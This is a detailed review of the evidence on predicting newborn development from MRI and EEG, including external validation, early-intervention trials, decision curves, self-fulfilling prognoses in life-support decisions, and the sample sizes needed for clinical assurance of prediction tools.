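At a single threshold, the combined model flagged 69 of the 80 infants who had an adverse outcome and 22 of the 150 who did not, giving a sensitivity of 86% (95% confidence interval about 77% to 92%) and a specificity of 85% (about 79% to 90%). Of the flagged infants, 76% had an adverse outcome, but that figure applies only where about 35% of all infants tested have one.

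The likelihood ratio offers a quick way to adapt the result. It is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 0.8625 / 0.1467 = 5.9. A flag multiplies the odds of an adverse outcome by this number:

odds after a flag = 5.9 × odds before the scan

At a prevalence of 35%, the odds of delay before a flag are 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.54. A flag raises them to 3.2, which is a probability of 76%. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 infants at three prevalences. Two of these come from the Connectome cohort, where 18% of infants had language delay and 5% had cognitive delay.

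| Prevalence | Affected and flagged | False alarms | Flagged infants who are affected | Unflagged infants who are affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 302 | 95 | 76% | 8.0% |
| 18% | 155 | 120 | 56% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 43 | 139 | 24% | 0.8% |

At a prevalence of 5%, three out of four flags would be false alarms. The high-risk group has a likelihood ratio of (38/80) / (5/150), or about 14, so its share of affected infants would also fall, from 88% to about 76% at a prevalence of 18% and about 43% at 5%.

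The table overstates how well the model would work at other hospitals, because sensitivity and specificity usually change when the prevalence does. The effect depends on why the prevalence is lower. If a hospital sees fewer badly affected infants, the remaining cases will tend to be harder to detect, and sensitivity will fall. If it counts only severe impairment as an adverse outcome, sensitivity may rise, because severe damage is easier to see. But infants with mild delay would then count as unaffected, and the model would still flag many of them, so specificity would fall. A hospital can use the calculation to decide whether a model is worth testing locally, but it would need its own results before quoting a risk to parents.

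### Preterm infants

Hu and colleagues searched four databases in July 2026. Their review describes no deep-learning or transformer model for predicting preterm infants' development that was tested on infants from another hospital. The review concentrates on functional MRI, so it could have missed tests that used ultrasound or structural scans.

*Early Brain Connections Offer Clues to Later Learning Skills* (Cincinnati Children's, 2026) describes the newest study by the Cincinnati group that includes He. The study compared functional MRI around the due date with later cognitive scores in 257 very preterm children. Children with stronger connections within and between certain brain networks tended to score better at ages two and three. These are associations across a group, and the hospital states that the findings do not establish a way to predict an individual child's development. Nehal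 Parikh, one of the lead researchers, says that work on a validated clinical test is under way.

The connections associated with cognition also differed somewhat between ages two and three. If this difference was not due to chance, a network trained to predict scores at age two could do worse at a hospital that tests children at three, even if the scans were identical.

The closest thing to an external test in preterm infants is *External Validation of a Multimodal Model for Predicting Outcomes in Preterm Newborns* (Routier, Touati and colleagues, 2025), which tested a simpler model for infants born at 23 to 28 weeks. The model uses medical records, the severity of any bleeding on head ultrasound, and several EEG features, all from the first two weeks of life. A statistical method condenses these into two scores without using the outcomes, and a decision tree then uses the scores to divide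 infants into three risk groups.

The researchers developed the model on 109 infants born between 2013 and 2018 at the university hospital in Amiens, France. They then tested it on 104 infants born there between 2018 and 2021, without changing its formulas or cut-offs. This counts as external validation because the infants came from a later period, but they were in the same hospital, whose staff probably recorded and read the EEGs in much the same way. The test therefore shows whether the model still works on infants born later, but not whether it works at other hospitals.

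The AUC was 0.92 in the development group and 0.86 in the later infants (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.93). The difference was not statistically significant, and it is smaller than some others. Routier and colleagues cite a support vector machine whose AUC was 0.98 in development and whose performance fell by 30% on validation. However, the three risk groups alone have an AUC of only about 0.78 in the later infants, calculated from the published counts, so the 0.86 presumably comes from a finer score.

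Low-risk infants did much worse than expected. Among the later infants, 20 of 58 (34.5%) had an adverse outcome, compared with 12% in the development group. The rate among high-risk infants hardly changed, from 92% in the development group to 90% in the later one. Routier and colleagues describe the model as well calibrated with a slight tendency to underestimate risk. This understates the error, because when the model predicted a risk of 20%, the observed rate was 37%. They suggest that some infants developed complications after the first two weeks, which the model could not take into account. That may be true, but it also applied to the development group, so it does not explain why the result got worse.

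The results also provide little information about development, because 51 of the 60 adverse outcomes (death or severe impairment) were deaths in intensive care. Only nine of the 53 survivors had severe impairment, which the researchers defined as reaching less than half of the milestones for the child's age on a screening test. A child with a Bayley-III score of 80 would probably count as a good outcome. The AUC therefore mostly measures how well the model predicts death, and doctors in Amiens may have considered the same EEG and ultrasound findings when they decided whether to continue treatment. The study also excluded 69 of the 173 infants admitted at these gestational ages because they did not meet its criteria, which included having both an EEG and an ultrasound in the first two weeks.

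An external test of a deep network in preterm infants looks feasible. The London and Cincinnati groups both have functional MRI and later cognitive scores for hundreds of children, so researchers could train a network on one cohort and test it unchanged on the other. This would be a demanding test because the cohorts differ in country, scanner and risk, but a poor result would not show which difference caused it. Researchers could narrow down the cause by comparing the network's errors in infants with similar gestational ages, ages at scan and amounts of head movement.

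Even 257 children would give only a rough estimate of the AUC. If 19% had cognitive delay, as in the very preterm London cohort, about 49 would be delayed, and an AUC of 0.75 would have a 95% interval of about 0.67 to 0.83. Several hospitals would probably have to combine their test data to get a more precise estimate.

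## Trials of scanning newborns and of early intervention

A correct prediction helps a child only if someone acts on it and the action works. Trials have tested these two steps separately. In one trial, families and doctors received either MRI or ultrasound results, and which they received made little difference to the children or their parents. In other trials, early developmental programmes raised preterm babies' cognitive scores, and the effect lasted until preschool age. Researchers mostly offered these programmes without regard to the babies' scans, so nobody knows whether a prediction would identify the children who benefit most.

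### MRI results against ultrasound results

*Effect of MRI on preterm infants and their families* (Edwards, Redshaw and colleagues, 2017) reported ePrime, a randomised trial of 511 infants born before 33 weeks at 14 London hospitals. Nearly all the infants had both an MRI and an ultrasound around their due date, but their families and doctors received only one of the two results, chosen at random. A physician who had not seen the other result then explained the images and the outlook to the parents. Because both groups went through the same procedures, any difference between them should come from which result was shared or from chance.

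The main outcome was the mother's anxiety, measured with a questionnaire on which scores below 40 count as normal. By 18 to 24 months, the average had fallen from 36.8 to 31.8 after MRI and from 37.6 to 33.6 after ultrasound. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but it never reached the 2.5 points the researchers had planned to detect, and they judged it clinically unimportant. Mothers whose children turned out to have moderate or severe motor impairment were more anxious after MRI than after ultrasound, while the other mothers were less anxious after MRI. Fathers' anxiety, quality of life and use of health services did not differ significantly between the groups.

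Edwards and colleagues conclude that brain imaging reduces mothers' anxiety. The trial can't show this, because every family received a result from one scan or the other, and anxiety may fall anyway as a baby grows.

The trial found no sign that an MRI result improves a child's development, though testing this was not its main purpose. The average cognitive score was 91.2 in the MRI group and 92.9 in the ultrasound group. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from about 4 points worse with MRI to 1 point better. An MRI cost £773 and routine ultrasound £458, a difference of £315 per infant.

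The researchers also checked how well each scan predicted the children's outcomes at about 20 months. They counted an MRI as a warning if it showed moderate or severe changes.

| Outcome | Children affected | MRI: sensitivity | MRI: positive predictive value | MRI: AUC | Ultrasound: sensitivity | Ultrasound: positive predictive value | Ultrasound: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe motor impairment | 7% | 61% | 28% | 0.74 | 29% | 48% | 0.64 |
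| Motor score below 85 | 15% | 39% | 39% | 0.64 | 16% | 57% | 0.57 |
| Cognitive score below 85 | 23% | 28% | 43% | 0.58 | 13% | 67% | 0.55 |
| Language score below 85 | 37% | 20% | 49% | 0.54 | 6% | 52% | 0.51 |

MRI detected 20 of the children with moderate or severe motor impairment, compared with 10 for the other scan, but it also gave 52 false positives, compared with 11. Neither scan predicted cognitive or language outcomes much better than chance, and their AUCs for these outcomes did not differ significantly.

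Because these AUCs come from a single yes-or-no reading, they equal the balanced accuracy. A reading with several grades could score higher, so comparing the table directly with a network's AUC would be unfair to the radiologists. The trial also left out brain volumes and diffusion measurements, which a network could use. The trial shows that the ordinary reading of a term-equivalent MRI adds little, but it does not establish whether a much better reading would add more.

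### Advice on routine MRI

Professional bodies do not recommend an MRI at term-equivalent age (around the due date) for every preterm infant. *Routine imaging of the preterm neonatal brain* (Guillot, Chau and Lemyre, 2020) sets out the position of the Canadian Paediatric Society, which reaffirmed it in January 2026. The society recommends ultrasound for all infants born before 32 weeks, at four to seven days and again at four to six weeks. Doctors may consider a term-equivalent MRI if ultrasound has shown moderate to severe abnormalities or the infant is at higher risk of white matter injury. They should first consider the purpose of the scan, including whether it will affect the child's access to specialised care.

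The British advice is similar. In *Neonatal Brain Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Austin, Connolly and colleagues (2024) recommend term-equivalent MRI only for preterm infants who have tissue injury on ultrasound or abnormal neurological signs, or who need a diagnosis. In the United States, the perinatal section of the American Academy of Pediatrics accepts that MRI findings correlate with development at two and five years, but finds too little evidence that routine scans improve long-term outcomes. Hand, Shellhaas and Milla report in *Routine neuroimaging of the preterm brain* that hospital practice varies a lot.

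Those who want more scanning point out that MRI shows diffuse white matter injury that ultrasound can miss. Pagnozzi and colleagues found early scans at least as predictive as later ones and see a potential clinical benefit in scanning before term-equivalent age. New equipment also makes early scans easier. Mass General Brigham's *Serial Brain MRI in Hospitalized Preterm Infants*, a trial registration, describes a small scanner with a built-in incubator that stands inside the intensive care unit, so staff don't have to move a fragile baby across the hospital. That unit already gives most of its extremely preterm infants an MRI at term-equivalent age.

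These are good reasons to expect better predictions, but the guidelines depend on whether children do better. Baker and Kandasamy (2022), in *Machine learning for understanding and predicting neurodevelopmental outcomes in premature infants*, link prediction to outcomes by stating that early intervention requires early identification of infants at risk. That is true only if places are scarce or the treatment is unsuitable for some babies. Otherwise a hospital could offer a programme to every very preterm infant without predicting which ones will have delays.

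### What early programmes achieve

The 2024 Cochrane review *Do early intervention programmes improve physical and mental development in babies born too early* combined trials of programmes that began in the first year of life and continued at home. It covers 44 trials with 5,051 infants born before 37 weeks. Most programmes taught parents how to support their baby's development, treated the baby directly, or did both.

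The results are standardised mean differences, meaning the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. Multiplying by 15 converts them roughly into points on a scale like the Bayley-III's.

| Outcome | Age | Trials | Children | Effect (95% confidence interval) | Approximate points | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Under 3 | 25 | 3,132 | 0.27 (0.15 to 0.40) | 4 | Low |
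| Cognitive | 3 to 5 | 9 | 1,524 | 0.39 (0.29 to 0.50) | 6 | High |
| Cognitive | 5 to 18 | 6 | 1,453 | 0.16 (−0.06 to 0.38) | 2 | Low |
| Motor | Under 3 | 23 | 2,737 | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.19) | 2 | Low |
| Motor | 3 to 5 | 3 | 264 | 0.08 (−0.16 to 0.32) | 1 | Moderate |
| Motor | 5 to 18 | 3 | 265 | −0.06 (−0.31 to 0.18) | −1 | Low |

The preschool gain in cognition is the most secure result. Only nine trials followed children to preschool age, and they may have tested better programmes, so the result doesn't show that the benefit grows after infancy. At school age, the interval for cognition still includes a gain of nearly 6 points, so Cochrane's plain-language summary is too strong on this point when it states that the programmes do not benefit development at that age. A more recent analysis of one randomised trial, summarised in Medical Dialogues' *Early Developmental Intervention Improves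 Long-Term Executive Function in Very Preterm Children*, found that, at school age, very preterm children whose parents had led a programme from intensive care to age two had better executive function (skills such as planning and self-control), though three of its domains showed no notable difference.

The motor results are weaker, which is a problem for using MRI to guide early intervention because MRI predicts motor problems best. *Early Intervention Including an Active Motor Component in Preterms*, a systematic review, suggests that general stimulation may not be enough to improve motor development, and that babies may need programmes in which they actively practise movements.

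An average gain of 4 points can reduce the number of children with delay. If every child in a group like ePrime's gained 4 points (0.27 standard deviations) and scores followed a bell curve, the share with cognitive delay would fall from 23% to about 16%. A programme for 100 children would therefore prevent delay in about seven. The other children would also gain 4 points, including those who would not have been delayed without the programme.

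### Whether scans can pick out who gains

No published trial appears to have used a neural network's prediction to select infants for an intervention programme. Some trials used scans to exclude the infants at highest risk. *Effects of Early Intervention on Visual Function in Preterm Infants*, a trial in Milan, excluded babies with major brain lesions on early ultrasound. *PREMM*, the protocol for a trial of massage by mothers, required an ultrasound showing no moderate or severe bleeding.

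*Multisensory Stimulation and Priming (MuSSAP) in 4-10 Months Old Infants* selected infants by scan, based on a visible injury rather than an estimated risk. This Dutch pilot trial set out to recruit 16 infants with damage on one side of the brain, who were at risk of cerebral palsy on one side of the body. Both groups received therapy for the arms and hands, and one also received sensory stimulation. Comparing the groups can therefore help choose between therapies, but it can't show what selecting infants by scan achieves.

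The Mass General Brigham study comes closest to acting on a graded prediction. It plans to give an enhanced programme of touch, sound and movement to 25 infants with advanced injury on early MRI, and the standard version to 25 with little or no injury. Another 25 will receive ordinary care. The researchers do not assign infants to these groups at random, so if the badly injured infants do worse, as they probably will, the study can't separate the effect of the programme from that of the injury.

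*Improving the outcome of infants born at <30 weeks' gestation*, the protocol for an Australian trial of preventive care at home, describes a more useful design. The researchers enrolled infants regardless of their scan results and randomised them within three groups: those with little white matter abnormality, those with moderate to severe abnormality, and those without an MRI. Each group has its own controls, so the researchers can test whether the programme worked better in infants with more injury.

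The children most likely to cross the cut-off of 85 with a programme are those who would otherwise have scored just under it. Children at higher risk have more room to improve, but a child with extensive damage may respond less, or may gain 4 points and still score well below 85.

The evidence so far is limited. Cochrane planned to compare infants with and without brain injury, but its review's summary reports no result for that comparison. *The Effect of Group-Based Early Parent Education on Development in Preterm Infants* tested eight group sessions for parents and found a larger cognitive gain at two years in infants born before 28 weeks. Infants with mild bleeds improved significantly in movement during the first year, while those without a recognised lesion improved in language at two. A significant result in one subgroup and not in another is weak evidence that the subgroups differ,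 because chance often produces that pattern.

A trial needs about 430 children to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations. Testing directly whether the effect differs between the higher-risk and lower-risk halves of the children takes about four times as many, or 1,720, if the difference is also 0.27 standard deviations. The largest trial in the Cochrane review had 915.

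### What each mistake costs

ePrime's figures for cognitive delay show how many mistakes of each kind a hospital would make if it acted on an ordinary MRI reading. Among 480 children, the reading flagged 31 who were later delayed and 41 who were not. It missed 80.

If the hospital used the result to decide who should have developmental check-ups and stopped seeing the 408 unflagged children, 80 of the 111 delayed children would lose their follow-up. Some might get no help until they struggled at school. The hospital would save a few appointments per child. *Neuroimaging at Term Equivalent Age*, a narrative review, concludes that imaging is too weak a basis for excusing infants from follow-up or selecting them for extra therapy.

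A false alarm can distress a family as well as take up its time. Parents of the 41 wrongly flagged children might spend two years expecting a delay that never comes. The same review quotes parents who wrote in 2012 that their child's MRI "served no purpose other than to traumatize a family". In ePrime, the effect of MRI on mothers' anxiety did not detectably depend on whether the scan predicted a bad outcome. But at most about 36 infants in the MRI group had such a scan, which is too few to rule out serious distress in some families.

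The case for prediction is stronger when therapy places are scarce. If the hospital had 72 places and gave them to the infants flagged on MRI, 31 would go to children with later cognitive delay. If it used ultrasound instead, it could first treat the 21 flagged infants, 14 of them with later delay, and fill the other 51 places by lot, which would reach about 11 more delayed children. Using MRI would therefore give about six more places to delayed children. At £315 extra for each of 480 infants, MRI would cost roughly £24,000 more per additional delayed child reached. Ranking infants by gestational age instead of drawing lots might narrow MRI's advantage further.

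### A decision curve for cognitive delay

A decision curve plots the net benefit of several policies against t, the lowest risk at which treatment seems worthwhile. The table gives five points on such a curve, calculated from ePrime's results for cognitive scores below 85 and expressed per 100 infants.

| Risk at which treatment is worthwhile | Unnecessary treatments accepted per delayed child | Treat all | Treat if MRI flags | Treat if ultrasound flags | Treat none |
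|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 19.1 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 14.6 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 30% | 2.3 | −9.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 40% | 1.5 | −28.1 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0 |

At a threshold of 20%, for example, each unnecessary treatment offsets a quarter of the benefit of a useful one, so treating only the flagged infants gives a net benefit of 31/480 − (41/480) × 0.25, or 4.3 per 100 infants. Treating everyone gives 111/480 − (369/480) × 0.25, or 3.9 per 100.

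Treating just the infants flagged by a yes-or-no test is better than treating all or none only if the risk threshold for treatment lies between the risk in unflagged infants and the risk in flagged ones. For MRI, these risks are 20% and 43%. At thresholds below 20%, even unflagged infants have a high enough risk to justify treatment. Above about 33%, ultrasound does better than MRI because it raises fewer false alarms. MRI is the best of these options only for thresholds from about 20% to 33%. This range does not account for MRI's extra cost or the uncertainty in the figures.

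Many doctors would accept far more than four unnecessary courses of a low-risk parent programme to reach one delayed child. Those doctors should offer it to all very preterm infants. The calculation understates the case for doing so because it counts treating a non-delayed child as a pure loss, although that child may also gain a few points. Prediction becomes useful when the treatment is intensive, expensive or in short supply.

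A better model would widen the useful range. With Bowe and colleagues' model, which used Swedish medical records, the risk of a cognitive score below 90 would be about 4% in unflagged infants and 33% in flagged ones, so the model would be useful for treatment thresholds between those values. This range is probably optimistic, because the researchers lowered the model's cutoff for flagging infants after seeing the test results. Still, a network that uses scans should have to outperform a medical-records model on a decision curve, as well as the options of treating all infants or none.

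### Life support in HIE

Decisions about life support need a separate analysis, because a wrong decision can't be reversed. They also concern different babies. Most preterm infants have their term-equivalent MRI after the acute illness is over, too late to guide intensive care. Babies with HIE are scanned while doctors and parents may still be deciding whether to continue life support. The Newborn Brain Society advises that an MRI during cooling may help them decide whether to move to comfort care, even though the full injury may not yet be visible.

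If parents and doctors would withdraw life support only when the risk of death or severe impairment was at least 99%, a test used for that decision would need a positive predictive value of at least 99%. Glass and colleagues' decision tree based on MRI and EEG reached only 83% in the British cohort, where it flagged about 24 infants. To show a value above 99% with the usual 95% interval, researchers would need to flag about 367 infants and find that all of them had a bad outcome, because 0.99³⁶⁷ is about 2.5%. Glass and colleagues point out that counting death and severe impairment as one outcome gives them equal weight, although many parents and doctors value them differently.

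### Predictions that make themselves come true

Withdrawing life support because of a scan can make the scan seem more accurate than it is. Suppose 20 infants have a severe-looking scan, and 12 of them would die or be severely impaired if all stayed on life support, so the scan's actual positive predictive value is 60%. Doctors withdraw life support from 10 of the 20, chosen without further knowledge of their prospects, and all 10 die. Six of the other 10 die or are severely impaired. That makes 16 bad outcomes among the 20 infants, for a measured predictive value of 80%. If doctors had withdrawn life support from all 20, the measured value would have been 100%.

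In general,

observed value = w + (1 − w) × true value

where w is the share of flagged infants from whom doctors withdraw life support. The four extra bad outcomes in the example are infants who would have survived without severe impairment. In the data, they count as correct predictions.

*Individualized Neuroprognostication in Neonates With Hypoxic-Ischemic Encephalopathy Treated With Hypothermia* (2025) retrospectively studied 152 cooled infants. Two investigators predicted outcomes mainly from MRI and agreed that 27 infants had injuries severe enough to consider redirecting care. Of these, 21 died. The deaths are weak evidence that the predictions were right, because the treating doctors may have acted on the same scans. Five of the six survivors had severe cerebral palsy, and the other had a mild form with swallowing and visual problems. This supports the investigators' judgement, but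 the exact 95% interval for the proportion with severe cerebral palsy is 36% to nearly 100%, and the survivors may differ from the infants who died.

In the American trial that Glass and colleagues used, 59 of the 105 bad outcomes were deaths. They say that the risk of a self-fulfilling prophecy is an inherent limitation of any model that predicts death. They believe that infants with severe findings who died after care was withdrawn would have been severely impaired, but accept that they can't be certain. When they repeated the analysis only in infants who survived to leave hospital, the tree's specificity and positive predictive value stayed at 88% or above. This is good evidence that withdrawing care did not create all of the tree's accuracy, but it doesn't show what would have happened to the infants who died.

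A network trained on such records would partly learn to predict which babies doctors withdraw life support from. Testing it at another hospital would not reveal this if doctors there withdraw life support for the same reasons. This problem applies to the externally tested HIE models whose outcome includes death. If doctors then acted on the network's predictions, later data would seem to confirm them even more strongly. Researchers can limit the problem by recording whether each death followed withdrawal and whether the scan influenced the decision, and by reporting results for survivors separately. Hospitals that rarely withdraw life support would provide the least distorted test.

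Early intervention can have the opposite effect. Of the 72 infants flagged on MRI in ePrime, 31 had cognitive delay. If a programme had prevented a third of those delays, about 21 would have remained, and the positive predictive value would have fallen from 43% to 29%. The predictions would have looked less accurate because the programme had worked, so a hospital that monitors a prediction tool has to record which infants received treatment.

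## What clinical assurance would require

Clinical assurance is the documented evidence and argument that a tool is safe and useful enough for a stated use in care. No tool that forecasts a newborn's development from an MRI appears to have it yet. The Cincinnati group published its study of 257 very preterm children on 2 November 2026. Nehal Parikh said afterwards that the research needed for "a validated, stand-alone clinical test" was still under way, and Cincinnati Children's expects scientists to use such scans as a research marker first.

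A hospital or regulator would need evidence in roughly this order:

1. a stated use, including the decision that the prediction would change
2. a frozen model
3. external validation, including calibration
4. results by gestational age, sex, language background, scanner and site
5. silent running, in which the tool processes live scans but nobody sees its predictions
6. a study of how clinicians use it
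7. a randomised trial
8. monitoring, with a rule for withdrawing the tool

Nothing up to and including silent running affects a baby's care, so a poor tool can fail there without harming anyone.

### A stated use and a frozen model

Lew and colleagues intend AI-OPiNE for babies with moderate to severe encephalopathy who were born at 36 weeks or later and had an MRI four to six days after birth. Doctors and researchers may use it, but parents may not. Lew and colleagues say it should help with prognosis but don't name the decision it would inform, which could range from booking a check-up to withdrawing life support.

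A more useful statement would be that, for infants born before 32 weeks who have an MRI at term-equivalent age, the tool sets the order of developmental appointments but never cancels one. Researchers would then know which infants to test, which outcome to predict and how much harm an error could do.

The developers have to freeze the network's weights and threshold, as well as the software that removes the skull from the image and rescales its brightness. If they retrain the network later, the validation results do not apply to the new version.

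American law allows some planned changes, which a company can describe in a predetermined change control plan along with how it will assess them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its final guidance on these plans for AI in August 2025, in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). For a newborn tool, the plan might cover adding a new make of scanner, and specify in advance which infants' scans will be used for testing and the lowest acceptable AUC.

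### How many infants a validation needs

A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 children with developmental delay and 100 without it. To reach 100 with delay, researchers need developmental test results for 2,000 infants if the prevalence is 5%, about 560 if it is 18% and about 290 if it is 35%. If a fifth of the families don't return for the test, researchers have to recruit 2,500, about 700 and about 360 infants respectively. Plotting a calibration curve requires about twice as many infants, because the usual minimum is 200 in each group.

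Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated model for COVID-19 patients, with 100 patients in each. Among patients with a predicted risk of 5% or less, the observed rate ranged from about 0 to 30% across the studies. A neonatal unit that validated a model on so few babies couldn't tell whether a predicted risk of 5% should have been 30%.

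Their method starts from the precision that researchers want. It calculates the sample size separately for four measures and takes the largest:

- the ratio of observed to expected cases, which shows whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall
- the calibration slope, which is 1 if the predictions are suitably spread out and below 1 if they are too extreme
- the AUC
- net benefit at the threshold for action

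The calibration slope usually needs the most people. For a well-calibrated model, the formula can be written as

N = 1 / [SE² × average of r(1 − r) × V]

where r is the predicted risk and SE is the target standard error of the slope. V is the variance of the predictions on the log-odds scale, with each infant weighted by r(1 − r). Riley and colleagues suggest an SE of 0.0765, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.85 to 1.15.

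The table applies the method to a model with an AUC of 0.75. It assumes that the log-odds follow bell curves of equal width in affected and unaffected children. Riley and colleagues recommend this assumption only as a last resort, but researchers rarely publish the real distribution for newborn models. At 5% prevalence, the average of r(1 − r) is 0.0448 and V is 0.85, so N is 1 / (0.00585 × 0.0448 × 0.85), or about 4,500.

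| Prevalence | Infants needed for 100 affected | For an AUC interval 0.1 wide | For a slope interval 0.3 wide | Affected infants in the slope sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 | 1,900 | 4,500 | 225 |
| 18% | 560 | 620 | 1,700 | 300 |
| 35% | 290 | 400 | 1,200 | 420 |

About 100 affected children are roughly enough to estimate the AUC when delay is rare, but not enough to assess calibration. The interval for the calibration slope would run from about 0.78 to 1.22 with 2,000 infants at 5% prevalence, and from about 0.70 to 1.30 with 290 infants at 35%. The external group in the mild HIE study had 230 infants, 80 of them affected, which is smaller than every figure in the last row.

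Riley and colleagues' examples show the same pattern. Their COVID-19 model needed 949 patients, including 408 who deteriorated. An earlier paper, *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Debray and colleagues, 2021), calculated that a model of heart valve failure, which had a prevalence of 1.8%, needed 9,835 patients.

These totals depend heavily on a subjective choice of precision. If researchers accepted a slope interval 0.4 wide, the required sample would fall from 4,500 infants to about 2,500. Riley and colleagues therefore advise simulating many calibration curves at the planned sample size and checking that the curves agree near the risk levels at which doctors would act.

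Validating predictions of the Bayley-III score instead of a label also takes many children if the predictions are weak. Estimating the calibration slope with a standard error of SE requires (1 − R²) / (SE² × R²) + 1 children, so the number rises as the model explains less of the variation in scores. SwiFT's squared errors imply an R² of about 0.13 for language and 0.03 for cognition. At those values, a validation would need roughly 1,100 children for language and 5,500 for cognition.

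### Results for particular groups of infants

A model can be well calibrated overall but make large errors within groups. In Chan and colleagues' Canadian cohort, a model that gave every child the cohort's 36% risk of a low language score would be perfectly calibrated overall. But it would underestimate the risk for children whose main home language was neither English nor French, 43.7% of whom had low scores. Researchers rarely check for such errors. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found 34 registered trials of AI devices authorised in the United States. Nine reported results for any subgroup, and none reported them by language.

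Testing a network separately by gestational age and sex can also show what it has learned. A network that only detects prematurity might have a fairly high AUC in a mixed cohort but an AUC near 0.5 among infants born at the same gestational age. Sex was a strong predictor of communication problems in Haider and colleagues' English data, and a network can probably infer it from brain size to some extent. If the network's AUC falls when researchers test boys and girls separately, part of its apparent skill came from inferring sex, which is already on the baby's chart.

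Most validation studies are too small to estimate a tool's performance precisely in each subgroup. Suppose a study of 2,000 infants includes 100 with delay, and a tenth of the infants were scanned on one make of scanner. About ten of the infants scanned on that make would have delay. If the tool detected six of ten, the exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in that subgroup would run from 26% to 88%.

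Testing many groups for significant differences in the tool's performance raises the risk of a false alarm. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% level, there is about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even if the tool works equally well for everyone. It is better to choose a few groups in advance, recruit extra infants from the small ones and decide what size of difference would matter. A wide confidence interval should count as missing evidence, and the hospital can restrict the tool's use until there is more.

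### Whether large cohorts can supply the numbers

The HEALthy Brain and Child Development (HBCD) study, the largest long-term study of early brain development in the United States, has enrolled over 5,000 families at 27 sites. *Diffusion MRI processing in the HEALthy Brain and Child Development study* gives a projected total of 7,200 infants. At 0–1 month, the protocol includes 10 minutes of structural MRI, 13 of diffusion MRI and 16 of resting-state fMRI (*HBCD Protocol Summary Visit 2*, 2026).

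At a prevalence of 5%, 360 of 7,200 children would have cognitive delay. To reach the 4,500 infants in the table, about 63% of those enrolled would need both a usable newborn scan and a later developmental test. For a language delay with a prevalence of 18%, 24% of those enrolled would be enough. The study could therefore provide enough infants for a general population if it keeps most of its families.

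Researchers can't yet use data release 2.1 to check predictions of development at age two, because its assessments stop at 17 months and it does not include the visits nearest that age, at 15 to 32 months. The *Release Notes & History* list 3,605 participants, with 2,310 visits at 0–1 month but only 679 at 9–15 months, partly because many children were still too young for the later visits.

Keeping families in the study may be hard. At least a quarter of the participants are meant to be women who used more than minimal amounts of alcohol, tobacco, cannabis or opioids during pregnancy. *Retaining infants and young children who experience transitions in care* discusses the difficulty of following children who move between carers. If those children are more likely to have delays, losing them would distort the prevalence estimate and the calibration results.

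The larger limitation is that the study doesn't specifically recruit sick newborns. It recruits volunteers during pregnancy and aims to reflect the social make-up of American mothers, as Si, Bandoli and colleagues (2024) explain in *Advancing high quality longitudinal data collection*. If about 1.5% of its babies are born before 32 weeks, roughly the national rate, 7,200 babies would include about 108 born that early. About 20 of those would have cognitive delay at the London cohort's 19% prevalence. The release also leaves out participants whose brain scan was rated "Abnormal", so researchers can't use it to test a tool on infants with obvious injuries.

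HBCD also uses a different outcome measure, the Bayley-4, so a model trained to predict Bayley-III scores below 85 would be tested against a somewhat different label. However, the study offers its tests in Spanish and records the language used, which would help with the language check. If researchers also train networks on HBCD data, they should set aside whole sites beforehand, or the largest cohort will no longer be available as an external test.

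For very preterm infants, existing cohorts are more promising. ePrime had cognitive results for 480 children, 111 of them with a delay, which meets the rule of thumb for validating a structural MRI model trained elsewhere. The Cincinnati cohort recruited from five intensive care units that cared for 95% of the region's babies born at 32 weeks or earlier, and *Maternal Hypertension and Adverse Neurodevelopment in a Cohort of Preterm Infants* includes 395 of its infants. Together the two cohorts might provide 150 to 190 children with cognitive delay, enough for a good estimate of the AUC. Estimating the calibration slope well would require about 1,500 infants in all, so other countries would have to contribute data.

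### Silent running, clinicians and a trial

In silent running, the hospital connects the frozen model to its scanner and stores the predictions where the clinical team can't see them. The hospital can then check things that can't be learned from a tidy research dataset, such as how often a baby's movement makes a scan unusable, whether files arrive mislabelled and how long a result takes.

By tracking the share of infants flagged, a hospital could detect a problem two years before the first outcomes are available. If validation suggested that the tool would flag 24% of infants, it should flag between about 18% and 30% of the first 200. A figure of 40% would mean that the scans or the babies differed from those in the validation.

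Silent running is worth continuing until those outcomes arrive, because it gives the last measurement of the tool's accuracy before doctors act on its predictions and possibly change the outcomes. Two years is a long delay, but a hospital could shorten it by starting the clinician study on old scans during the silent run.

In that study, doctors would make a decision about each infant from the usual information, then decide again after seeing the prediction. Researchers could count how often the prediction corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. They would look particularly for automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite good evidence against it. They should also test how doctors explain the result to parents, because parents can easily come away believing that a flagged infant is already known to be delayed.

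A randomised trial then has to show that using the tool improves care or outcomes. A trial that randomised every infant would have to be very large, because most children would receive the same care with or without the tool. Detecting an early programme's average effect of 0.27 standard deviations takes about 430 children. If the tool brought that programme to one extra child in five, the average effect would shrink to 0.054, and the trial would need 25 times as many children, or about 10,750.

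Researchers could instead calculate every infant's prediction and randomise only those whose care it would change. They would need about 430 such infants, which means scanning about 2,150. This design gives no information about the other infants, but the tool would not change their care.

Large trials of imaging AI are possible. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

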